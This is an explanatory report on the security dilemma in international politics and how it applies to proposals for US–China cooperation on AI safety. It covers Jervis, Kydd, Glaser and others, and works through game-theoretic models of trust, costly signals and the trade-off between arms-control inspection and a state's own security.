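# The security dilemma in AI: why offers of safety cooperation between rival states arouse suspicion, and what can reduce it

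## The security dilemma, and four ways a safety offer can look like a threat

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another feel less safe, so both may end up worse off without either wanting it. Scholars of international politics developed the idea early in the Cold War to explain how governments with no wish to attack each other could still end up in an arms race or a war. It applies to AI because two states can compete over the technology while sharing a fear of it, for instance that AI systems will slip out of human control or help terrorists make weapons. If one state proposes working together on such dangers, the other has to judge the purpose of the proposal without being able to observe the proposer's intentions directly. The United States and China are the two states most often discussed in this context.

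### Fear without an aggressor

The political scientist John Herz named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups without a common government, such as states, have to worry that others will attack or dominate them, so they acquire power to protect themselves. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn, even if no group wants conquest. Since nobody ever feels entirely safe, the competition has no natural stopping point, and Herz called it a vicious circle.

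The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament in 1951 but emphasized a different cause. Booth and Wheeler write in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008) that for Herz, fear created a structure of conflict between groups, while for Butterfield, the fear itself came from people's inability to grasp how their own peaceful intentions could frighten anyone else. Butterfield called this the "irreducible dilemma". According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz's thought, he saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome their mutual suspicion.

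British naval policy before 1914 shows the blind spot. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. He concluded that Germany ran no corresponding risk. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, calls the British position half correct. The German navy was directed against Britain, but the Royal Navy could threaten Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel, which the Germans knew well and the British often overlooked.

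### When the dilemma is severe and when it is mild

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, asked why the dilemma does not ruin everybody all the time. His answer rests on two variables.

One factor is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. Jervis splits this into questions of money and timing. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. If striking first brings a large benefit, a crisis can turn into a war even between states that would both prefer peace.

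The other variable is whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Where the two differ, a state can make itself safer without frightening its neighbours. Jervis's best example is the missile-carrying submarine. He thought its missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were of little use against other submarines, so they served mainly to retaliate. Each superpower could therefore build as many as it liked without the other having to respond. Land-based missiles in silos could also retaliate against cities, but they could destroy the other side's silos too, so a rival learned little about their purpose by counting them.

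Putting the two variables together gives four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. Europe before 1914 comes close. | The dilemma operates, but peaceful states can often find compatible policies. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
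| **Offence and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, whose choice of weapons gives warning. | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

Leaders' beliefs about military technology matter as much as the technology itself. In 1914 trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, but most decision makers expected a short, easy war that the attacker would win. Jervis argues that Europe could have lived in the doubly stable world in the first decade of the century if its leaders had understood the technology they had.

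Jervis was writing about armies and missiles, so applying his scheme to AI takes some extrapolation. AI seems to fit fairly clearly among the cases where offence and defence are hard to tell apart. The same model can help a chemist find a drug, help a factory plan its production, or find a flaw in a power company's software that an engineer would repair and an attacker would exploit. An observer who sees a large data centre cannot tell which of these uses its owner intends. Software is also hard to count. A missile occupies a silo, but an engineer can copy a model onto other machines and leave nothing for a satellite to photograph.

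Jervis described two worlds in which offence and defence look alike. In the milder one, he thought, the level of a rival's arms spending would still give important evidence about its intentions. Spending on AI gives weaker evidence, since a state would buy the same chips for an ambitious civilian economy as for an ambitious military.

Whether AI favours offence or defence is harder to say. A model that finds software flaws helps whichever side uses it first, and a defender who gets it early can fix them before anyone attacks. The answer may well differ between cyberattack, drones and biological weapons. But if leaders believe that a short lead in AI will decide everything, they will act as though offence had the advantage, even if they are wrong, much as the general staffs did in 1914.

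### Two models, two opposite remedies

Jervis's earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), describes two ways to understand a rival's arms buildup, which imply opposite policies. In the spiral model, both sides want security, but each reads the other's defensive steps as hostile, so a tough response confirms the rival's fears and makes matters worse. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is watching for weakness. Concessions then make matters worse because the rival takes them as a sign that further demands will succeed.

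The model that fits depends on what kind of state the rival is. A *security-seeking* state prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a rival's restraint, while a *greedy* state prefers the reverse. "Greedy" is the standard term in the literature and implies no moral judgement. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024), an essay on American policy towards China and Russia, notes that the usual prescription for a greedy state is straightforward deterrence through building up military advantages and communicating resolve. An insecure rival is harder to deal with, because those same measures may be what frightens it.

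Governments have erred both by trusting rivals too much and by trusting them too little. The British in the 1930s, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War, assumed that Hitler had limited grievances and that a fair settlement would satisfy him. Jervis remarks that their policy was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but it helped destroy Europe when applied to the Germany that existed. France may have made the opposite mistake in the 1920s, when it answered every German assertion quickly and kept a larger army than Britain did. Sometimes planners do not consider restraint at all. A British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the Persian-Afghan border compared what would happen if Britain alone built, Russia alone built, or both built. It favoured building but, as Jervis points out, did not mention the possibility that neither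 side would build a railway.

### The objection that the conflict may be real

Randall Schweller attacked the whole idea of the security dilemma in a 1996 article, *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias*, and returned to the subject in *The logic and illogic of the security dilemma and contemporary realism* (2010). He argues that if every state wanted only security, and all of them knew it, none would have anything to fear. The obvious source of fear is a state that wants more than security. But if such a state exists, its neighbours are right to arm, and the conflict is not a tragic misunderstanding. The dilemma exists only if neither side wants to dominate.

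The usual reply is that states can fear a greedy rival even if none exists, because nobody can rule one out. Jervis adds that even perfect knowledge of a rival's present aims would not solve the problem, because leaders cannot bind their successors and new opportunities arise. Booth and Wheeler concede part of Schweller's point. They say that once a government has concluded that another state is a definite threat, it faces a "strategic challenge" rather than a security dilemma. They add that the government may be mistaken, and will then create the hostility it thought it had found.

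Offensive realists, who hold that great powers seek advantage over each other whenever they can, make a different version of the objection. Mearsheimer (2025), in *War and International Politics*, describes politics as fundamentally conflictual, with violence always possible. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete, which is in one respect the reverse of Schweller's conclusion. He also thinks this account explains more than Jervis's balance of offence and defence. The practical implication for a government that receives an offer of cooperation is much the same, though. It should expect rivalry to continue and judge the offer accordingly.

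This position is stronger than people who hope for cooperation tend to admit. A greedy state benefits when others think it is frightened, so it has a strong reason to appear that way. Misplaced trust is also the more dangerous error, because it can end in defeat, while needless suspicion wastes money and goodwill. And two states can have a real conflict even if neither is greedy. After the United States took the Philippines, neither it nor Japan could protect its own territory by military means without weakening the other's defences, and better mutual understanding would not have changed the geography that caused the problem.

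The objection does not provide a way to identify the greedy state. Two security-seeking states that both assume the worst will arm, spy and refuse each other's proposals, just as two greedy states would, so an outsider cannot tell from their competition which kind of rivalry it is. Motives can also be mixed. Historians have long asked whether Germany in 1914 wanted to become a world power or merely to support a weakening ally. Jervis finds the question somewhat misleading because German leaders saw war as the best route both to expansion and to keeping what they had.

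### An offer is an act too

The examples so far have been fleets, missiles and railways, but a state cannot see its rival's reasons for offering to cooperate either. Booth and Wheeler divide the security dilemma into a *dilemma of interpretation* (what does this move mean?) and a *dilemma of response* (what should we do about it?). They have military and political moves in mind, but a proposal for joint work on AI safety raises both questions just as a new missile does.

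A defensive measure can still look like a threat. The George W. Bush administration said its missile defence plans were meant to protect against a limited attack by Iran or North Korea. But Russian and Chinese planners have long thought that American missile shields could support an attack, because a country could strike first and then stop the few missiles that survive. By the same reasoning, Cold War arms controllers favoured missile defences around missile fields but opposed them around cities, where shielding the population from retaliation would alarm the other side.

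An honest proposer also has trouble sounding different from a dishonest one. Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to play down what it would gain from exploiting the other side and stress what it would gain from mutual cooperation. This is sensible advice, but a greedy state would follow it too. Later scholars have therefore looked for signals that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by copying.

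The proposer may also misread a refusal. When the United States Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He added that any nation claiming to be its target should recall the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no man pursues them. By this reasoning, any Soviet objection to the alliance would be an admission of guilt. A government offering help with AI safety could similarly argue that only a reckless rival would refuse. If the rival refuses out of fear, and the proposer takes this as proof of recklessness and speeds up its own programme, a sincere offer of help will have started a spiral.

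### Four suspicions

The things a government might fear in such an offer fall into four groups. The grouping is this report's own, although Jervis anticipated parts of it. The examples are hypothetical.

A safety offer may freeze the proposer's lead. Suppose the state with the stronger AI industry proposes that neither side train models above a certain size for two years, because nobody yet knows how to control them. The trailing state will notice that the pause preserves its rival's advantage. If the trailing state made the same proposal, the leader could suspect it of wanting time to catch up. Any plan to slow AI down, such as those in dispute in September 2026, can raise one of these two suspicions.

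A safety offer may expose secrets. Suppose each government invites the other's specialists to test its most capable model, before release, for how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. The visitors need access to the model, and they will want to talk to the engineers who built its safeguards. They go home knowing where the model is weak and perhaps how to get round its protections. Jervis counts inspection among the things that ease the security dilemma, since it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers, but a government may fear what else the inspectors learn.

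Joint research can also make the rival more capable. For example, two states might work together to make AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, follow instructions more reliably. Such agents would be less likely to cause accidents, but also more useful to a military that wants to plan an operation or break into a network. Jervis holds that a state should welcome even gains from cooperation that go entirely to the other side, because they give the other side a reason to keep cooperating. He adds in a footnote that these gains must not strengthen the other side so much that it becomes a greater menace later. Whether a given piece of safety research meets that condition is a hard technical question.

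Finally, an agreement may bind only the side that keeps its word. For example, two governments might promise never to let AI systems launch attacks on power grids. One writes the promise into law, where courts and journalists can hold officials to it, while the other's armed forces carry on in secret. For Jervis, the fear of being exploited in this way drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and its strength depends on how much a state would lose. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other side does. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the country's margin of safety was large enough to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while. Supporters thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. People who expect a brief lead in AI to be decisive are in the supporters' position, and they will find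 it very hard to accept any promise they cannot check.

The list leaves out some fears. Jervis notes that states may resist a profitable partnership because the partner could later threaten to end it, as when de Gaulle threatened to break up the Common Market unless the other members gave way. A country that came to depend on a rival's safety tools would be open to the same pressure.

Any of these suspicions can be correct, either because the proposer is greedy and designed the offer to do the harm the other side fears, or because a sincere offer does that harm anyway. Between the world wars, the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald defended his country's naval policy to the Japanese by saying that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." Jervis does not doubt this, but a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. Similarly, a two-year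 halt to training preserves the leader's advantage whatever the leader intended by proposing it. Proof of good faith would therefore address only suspicions about motives, and the proposer has to change the terms of the offer to address suspicions about its effects.

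## Formal models: how states that cannot see each other's motives can build trust

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its models can show how much a state must trust a rival before restraint makes sense, and how the rival could earn that trust. In the simplest models, two states each have two options. Here, each state can *restrain* itself, for example by holding back an AI system it does not know how to control, or *race*. The payoffs below are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is state A's.

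### The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma

Two security-seeking states play an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

| Two security-seeking states | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does best by doing whatever it expects B to do, since matching B earns it 3 rather than 2 if B restrains and 1 rather than 0 if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither state can gain by changing course alone. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) traces the idea to Rousseau, who imagined two hunters. They can catch a stag only if both hunt it, but each can catch a less valuable hare alone, so a hunter who doubts his companion goes after the hare.

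Greedy states differ in one number. Exploiting a rival's restraint pays them 4, which is more than they would get from sharing in it.

| Two greedy states | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both states race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. More trust would not help, because a greedy state that felt sure of its rival's restraint would take advantage of it by racing. Repetition may help, since a state that expects to face the same rival for years can hold back for fear of retaliation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that this cooperation depends on how precisely each side can observe the other's actions.

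If a security-seeking state faces a greedy one, the greedy state races, and the security-seeking state does best to race too. All three pairings can therefore lead to the same arms race, but reassurance can stop it only if both states seek security. Which of these games describes a race to superintelligent AI is disputed.

### How much trust restraint requires

If two governments knew they were in an assurance game, they should be able to agree on restraint. Jervis thought spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them, but the political scientist Andrew Kydd explained how they can happen without anyone making a mistake. In his models, each state knows its own type but not its rival's, so it does not know which of the two tables applies. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997) showed that an arms build-up can then make a rival more fearful even if neither government is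 psychologically biased. Greedy states have more reason to arm, so arming is some evidence that a state is greedy.

The payoffs above determine how much trust restraint requires. Let *p* be the probability that a security-seeking state assigns to its rival showing restraint. The state's expected payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is at least as good only if *p* is 1/2 or more. At 0.4, restraint yields 1.2 and racing yields 1.4, so the state races. If two security-seeking states both hold this estimate, both race and get 1 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

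The more a state would lose by misplacing its trust, the more confident it must be of its rival's restraint before it cooperates. Suppose defence has the advantage, so that a state still gets 0.8 if its rival exploits it. Cooperation is then worthwhile if the chance of the rival's restraint is above one in six. If being exploited would be a disaster worth −3, that chance must be above four in five. This example puts numbers on Jervis's argument about offence and defence.

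Trust also has to be mutual. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider a state that everyone knows to be security-seeking but that strongly distrusts its rival. This state will race, and its rival, even if it is security-seeking too, will foresee this and race in response. Proving its own good faith would therefore not be enough for a government to prevent a race, because its rival would also need to believe that the government trusted it enough to hold back.

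### How a small doubt can grow

Kydd's models have only two types of state, so if greedy states are rare enough, security-seeking states can ignore them. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that this result can fail when states differ by degree.

In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. The cost of building, *c*, differs between states, and each state knows only its own. It includes money and anything else the leader would have to give up. A state suffers a loss, *d*, if only its rival builds, and this loss is larger than any state's cost of building. A state that builds alone gains a small advantage, *µ*. A state whose cost is below *µ* will build whatever it expects its rival to do, which makes it greedy in the sense used here.

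Suppose such states are very rare. A state with a cost slightly above *µ* would prefer that nobody built, but it will build in case its rival is greedy. States with slightly higher costs then have both groups to worry about, so they build too, and the same reasoning applies to states with still higher costs. If *p* is the chance that the rival builds, a state builds when *c* is no more than (1 − *p*)*µ* + *pd*.

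Suppose, for example, that costs range evenly from 0 to 10, *d* is 12 and *µ* is 0.1. Only 1 per cent of states would then build whatever they expected others to do. Once the others allow for that 1 per cent, about 2 per cent build, then nearly 4 per cent, then 5 per cent. After ten rounds of this reasoning the figure is 30 per cent, and after seventeen every state builds. This can happen before any weapon appears, because both governments can work through all the rounds in advance.

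In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an arms race is the only equilibrium, however few greedy states there are, if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* at every level of cost, where *F*(*c*) is the share of states with a cost of *c* or less. An even spread of costs meets this "multiplier condition". The condition fails if states with low costs are sufficiently rare, because a state with a moderate cost is then so unlikely to meet one that it need not arm as a precaution. The unravelling also requires each state to be unsure of the other's cost. If everybody knew one state's cost and greedy states were rare, restraint would almost always be possible.

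This result is the strongest formal support for the view that mutual fear can cause an arms race even when nearly every state would prefer that nobody armed. It is less clear how far the result applies to real governments, because it assumes a continuous range of states, each slightly more willing to arm than the next, and officials who follow a long chain of reasoning.

### When talk helps

Diplomats would presumably try to stop this by talking. But each state wants its rival to stay unarmed whatever it plans to do itself, so honest and dishonest states again have reason to say the same things. An arms control treaty has the same weakness without a court to enforce it. Game theorists call such statements *cheap talk* because a state gives up nothing by making them and isn't bound by them.

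Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which talk builds trust. It divides states into three groups. The very tough have the lowest costs of arming and include all the greedy states, the fairly tough come next, and the normal states make up the large majority. Each state sends either a conciliatory or an aggressive message before deciding whether to build weapons.

| | B is very tough and sounds conciliatory | B is fairly tough and sounds aggressive | B is normal and sounds conciliatory |
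|---|---|---|---|
| **A is very tough and sounds conciliatory** | Both build | Both build | Only A builds |
| **A is fairly tough and sounds aggressive** | Both build | Neither builds | Both build |
| **A is normal and sounds conciliatory** | Only B builds | Both build | Neither builds |

The fairly tough states send aggressive messages because they care most about matching what the rival does. Such a message makes an arms race more likely, but it removes the uncertainty about what will follow. It also separates these states from the rest, which breaks the chain of fear. A normal state that hears a conciliatory message knows that it faces either another normal state or a very tough one, and if very tough states are rare enough, it can trust its rival. In the model, talk can then cut the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

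The drawback is that normal states sometimes trust a very tough one, which sends friendly messages while arming in secret. Baliga and Sjöström prove that in any equilibrium where talk prevents some arms races, such states sometimes arm alone against peaceful opponents. They give examples of both sincere and deceptive diplomacy. Before the First World War, Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913 in what they regard as a sincere attempt to avoid a race with Germany. In 1935 Hitler accepted a naval agreement that limited his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, with no intention of keeping it.

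A conciliatory proposal on AI safety could likewise come from the most peaceful governments or the most aggressive ones. A recipient would be right to take it seriously only if it already thought aggressive governments were rare. The model also has equilibria in which both sides ignore what they hear, so talks may fail even between states that could have benefited from them. If both states are known to be greedy, talk has no effect.

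### An opening step that carries risk

Words alone are weak evidence of a state's motives, so Kydd turns to the *costly signal*, an act that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by copying. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) and Kydd's 2005 book describe a game in which two states choose twice between restraint and racing. In the first round, only part of what matters to them is at stake. Each state then sees what the other did, and they choose again with the rest at stake.

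Suppose the payoffs are the same as before and each state again puts the chance that its rival is security-seeking at 0.4, which was too low for restraint when everything was at stake at once. Now suppose the stakes are split into two stages, the first worth 0.6 of the total and the second worth 0.4. If a state's rival races in the first stage, the state races in the second. If both restrain in the first stage, each concludes that the other is security-seeking. A greedy state that restrained in the first stage can then exploit its rival in the second.

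A security-seeking state that restrains in the opening has a 0.4 chance of meeting another security-seeking state. If it does, both restrain throughout and it gets 3. Otherwise it gets nothing from the opening and 0.4 from racing afterwards. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.44. If it races from the start, its expected payoff is 0.4 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) + 0.6 × 1 = 1.24, so it restrains.

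A greedy state could copy the opening step and exploit its rival afterwards, which would give it 0.4 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4) + 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.60. Racing at once gives it 0.4 × (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1) + 0.6 × 1 = 1.72, so it does better by racing, which reveals that it is greedy. The same calculation gives very different results for a smaller and a larger opening step.

| Share of the stakes in the opening | Security-seeking state: restrain or race | Greedy state: restrain or race | What happens |
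|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.74 or 1.04 | 2.10 or 1.12 | A greedy state would copy the step |
| 0.6 | 1.44 or 1.24 | 1.60 or 1.72 | Only the security-seeking state restrains |
| 0.9 | 1.26 or 1.36 | 1.30 or 2.08 | Neither restrains |

If the opening step is worth only 0.1 of the total, a greedy state gives up so little that it would take the step too if that would convince its rival. The rival therefore cannot fully believe it. If every greedy state took the step, seeing it would leave the rival's trust at 0.4, where it began. A step worth 0.9 would be convincing, but too risky for a security-seeking state to take. In this example, the step has to be worth between about 0.55 and 0.8 of the total to be both convincing and safe enough to take.

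The step works because the two types of state value the gamble differently. A security-seeking state loses nothing if its rival responds in kind, and it learns whom it is dealing with before committing the rest, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare to buying an option. A greedy state faces the same danger that its rival will race, but by restraining itself it also gives up an immediate chance to exploit the rival.

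Offensive realists doubt that states can ever find a gesture with the right amount of risk. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, call this the "Goldilocks problem": a gesture is either so risky that even peaceful states avoid it or so safe that hostile states make it too. Kydd argued in his 2005 book that security-seeking states can always find a suitable gesture, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", by starting with a smaller one when trust is lower.

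That answer depends on the payoffs. In the example here, no opening separates the two types once trust falls below one in six. The greedy state can win more in the second stage than the security-seeking state (4 against 3), so it is more willing to gamble when trust is very low. With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, the best outcome is worth the same to both types, and some opening works at any level of trust above zero. Kydd's general condition is that trustworthy states must be willing to take more risk for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Offensive realists could reasonably reply that this condition fails when the gain from a successful deception is very large.

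Even where a suitable step exists, states may not take it, because if each expects the other to race in both stages, racing is still the best response for both. Yoder and Haynes tested the game on students, who followed the predicted pattern but cooperated much less often than Kydd's model implies. Some stakes may also be impossible to divide. If most of the advantage in AI came from one breakthrough, no first step would be large enough to reveal a state's motives yet small enough that the state could survive losing what it risked.

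The example also shows why many diplomatic gestures change few minds. Confidence-building measures (CBMs), such as hotlines and notifications, reduce uncertainty without limiting what either side can build. A greedy state loses almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline, so its agreement is weak evidence about its intentions. A state would give much stronger evidence by halting a large training run for several months before knowing whether its rival would do the same, provided the rival could confirm the halt. A hotline may still prevent a war by letting a government explain that an AI system has malfunctioned.

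### Osgood's graduated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed something similar long before these models. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he called it *graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction*, or GRIT. He thought US-Soviet negotiations stalled because each side demanded proof of good faith before moving, and that one side should therefore move first without waiting for an agreement.

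Under GRIT, a government announces that it intends to reduce tension and then takes a series of modest steps on its own. It publicly announces each step and its date in advance, carries it out on schedule, and invites the rival to respond without making the step depend on a response. The rival should be able to verify each step. The government continues for some time even if the rival does nothing, because a suspicious rival will probably dismiss the first few steps as propaganda. Throughout, it keeps enough military strength to retaliate. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps can be larger and riskier. If the rival tries to take advantage, the government resists firmly and then resumes the steps.

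Kydd's reasoning supports the graduated part of this plan. The first steps may be too small to distinguish a security-seeking state from a greedy one, but later steps can carry enough risk to do so. His reasoning gives less support to the idea that persistence alone will win over a rival, since a greedy state could answer a dozen low-risk gestures with a dozen of its own. Psychologists later tested GRIT in the laboratory, and scholars have compared it with Mikhail Gorbachev's unilateral steps in the late 1980s.

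Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe another advantage of moving first. In the example with trust at 0.4, two security-seeking states that choose simultaneously over the whole stakes will both race. The result changes if one state chooses first, visibly and irreversibly. If it races, the other will race too, and the first state gets 1. If it restrains itself, a security-seeking rival can safely do the same, so the first state expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Restraint is now the better choice, even though neither state's trust has changed. But the advantage disappears if the rival would mistake restraint for racing more than one time in six. Some AI measures would also be reversible, because a laboratory that pauses a training run can usually start it again.

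### When the two sides read a step differently

The example of the opening step assumed that each state sees the other's actions correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish *mistrust*, which is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, from *misperception*, which is an imperfect view of the rival's actions. They add *misunderstanding*, in which a state does not know how its rival has perceived its own actions. For instance, most Americans considered Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

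Suppose that a state mistakes its rival's restraint for racing one time in ten and never makes the opposite mistake. With the opening of 0.6, a security-seeking state still does better to restrain, with an expected payoff of about 1.38, against 1.24 if it races. But even if both states are security-seeking, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one of them misreads the other and races in the second stage. A state that initially saw a 60 per cent chance that its rival was greedy would raise that to 94 per cent after such a misreading. Usually only one side makes the mistake. The other, unaware of it, restrains again and is betrayed, just as it would have expected to be by a greedy state.

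When states interact over many rounds, their chance of building trust depends heavily on whether each knows how the other has interpreted its actions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that if both sides can see each misperception when it occurs, two security-seeking states eventually recognize each other and settle into peace, because each can keep trying until the other understands its intentions. If the misperceptions are private, the states can fall into a permanent conflict in which neither learns anything more about the other.

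Scholars who model these conflicts disagree about how often suspicion is mistaken. Kydd concluded from one of his models that tragic spirals between security-seeking states are probably a small proportion of conflicts, especially when information is good. Most conflicts would then involve a state that really is greedy, much as Schweller would expect. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that in a continuing rivalry, tragic conflict can remain quite likely even as the chance of any single misperception shrinks towards zero. But their model assumes that states consider only immediate payoffs, while real governments sometimes also consider the future value of clearing up a misunderstanding.

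A government can reduce the danger by telling its rival how it has interpreted a step. Regular consultations on AI could allow this even if they revealed almost nothing about motives. Announcing each step in advance, as Osgood advised, helps for the same reason, although a rival may still disagree about what the step means.

### When a security-seeking state should choose restraint

Arming and restraint are both dangerous for a security-seeking state. Charles Glaser argues, in articles from the 1990s and in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), that such a state should often prefer to cooperate, even if it cares only about its own safety. He argues that other realists counted the risk that a rival might cheat on an agreement but gave too little weight to the risk that the state might lose an arms race or set off a spiral.

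Glaser argues that the choice between restraint and competition depends on the state's motives, its material situation and what each side knows about the other's motives. The material situation includes the state's power relative to its rival and Jervis's two variables. Restraint is more attractive if the rival could match any build-up, if defence has the advantage so that a period of cheating would not be fatal, and if the state has some reason to believe the rival is security-seeking. Competition makes more sense if the state can gain a lasting military advantage or if its rival is probably greedy. Since these conditions vary, Glaser rejects the offensive realists' claim that the international system generally pushes states to compete.

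He also describes three ways to show peaceful motives, each with different risks. Two states can agree to limit arms. One state can shift towards defensive forces, if its rival can tell them from offensive ones. A state can also restrain itself unilaterally and accept a somewhat weaker defence than it would like. Unilateral restraint is the closest to Kydd's opening step, because the vulnerability makes the gesture convincing. The shift to defensive forces may be the hardest of the three to demonstrate in AI, because the same model can serve defence and attack.

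A rival may not respond to toughness with toughness. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that each side's toughness encourages the other's when losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness by one side tends to make the other back down, and a state that shows restraint may embolden its rival.

The rival may also be both greedy and afraid. In 1992 Glaser criticized Jervis's spiral and deterrence models for overlooking such states. Threats can make an insecure greedy state more dangerous by increasing its fear, while concessions can give it an opportunity to act on its greed. A government facing such a rival would want to make the rival safer without becoming easier to attack, for example by helping it prevent AI accidents in ways that add nothing to its military strength.

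## Formal models: why inspection can endanger the state that is inspected

A state that doubts its rival's promise of restraint could ask to send inspectors. If the inspectors caught cheating quickly, an agreement could hold even between greedy states, because neither would have to trust the other's motives. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of its output, and ask why rivals still so seldom agree to spend less when all would gain. They argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is keeping its promise. The extra information can help the inspectors' government in a war or an arms race, so even an honest state may have good reason to keep them out.

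### What it takes to deter cheating

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B may arm and state A may monitor it. The two divide a set of disputed issues worth 1 in each period. If B acquires new weapons, it can demand a larger share. A can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, which the model treats alike, as costly ways for A to protect its position. Under a deal, B stays unarmed and A gives it better terms on the disputed issues. A withdraws those terms if it catches B cheating.

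Suppose first that there are no inspectors, so A relies on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. A deal is then possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W* − *V*].

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value of a payoff in the next period, relative to the same payoff now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret work gives B the new weapons | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects work that has not yet succeeded | 0.1 or 0.3 |
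| *k* | Cost to B of one period's work | 0.05 |
| *S* | What the two states together gain from having a deal | 1 |
| *W* | What B can expect once it has the new weapons | 5 |
| *V* | What B can expect if there is no deal | 1 |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which with these numbers is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.31. The left-hand side is the deterrent. *S* is the most A can offer B for complying, and therefore the most A can threaten to take away. B loses this reward if A detects its work. B also loses it if the work succeeds, because B will then reveal its new weapons to gain bargaining power.

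If A detects unfinished work with probability 0.1, the deterrent is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 1 = 0.171. This is less than 0.31, so B would cheat and no deal is possible. With a detection probability of 0.3, the deterrent rises to 0.333 and a deal can hold. The break-even probability is about 0.27, so A can deter cheating even if it would miss most of B's secret work in any one period.

The more a state could gain by cheating, the more closely its rival has to watch it. Coe and Vaynman compare a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons with a complete ban. A few hidden weapons would matter much less under the limit, so it needs less monitoring.

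### When inspectors learn too much

Suppose B admits inspectors, who raise the probability of detection to 0.5. That is more than enough to deter secret work in this example, but the deal can still fail because A may now be tempted to break it.

Over all future periods, the disputed issues are worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. Suppose that without inspections, a conflict would leave A with 8 and B with 1 and destroy the remaining 1. Inspectors may discover where B's forces are weak, which improves A's prospects in a conflict. Call A's new expected payoff from conflict *M*. A will keep the deal only if it receives at least *M*. B must receive at least what it could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. Both amounts have to fit into the total, which gives Coe and Vaynman's second condition, slightly rearranged:

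*M* + λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V* − *k*/δ ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Expelling the inspectors and arming is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.05/0.9, or about 1.34, to B. If the inspectors learn little and *M* is 8.4, the two claims add up to 9.74 and a deal is possible. If the inspectors learn a great deal and *M* is 9, the claims add up to 10.34, and no division of the issues could keep both states in the deal, however good the inspectors were at catching cheats. In this example, a deal is possible only if *M* is no higher than about 8.66.

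B must be open enough to convince A that it is complying, but not so open that A would do better to exploit what it learns. This is the *transparency–security trade-off*. A may sincerely promise not to exploit the information, but B cannot enforce that promise. If no level of openness meets both requirements, B will refuse inspections and A will be unable to tell reliably whether B is arming.

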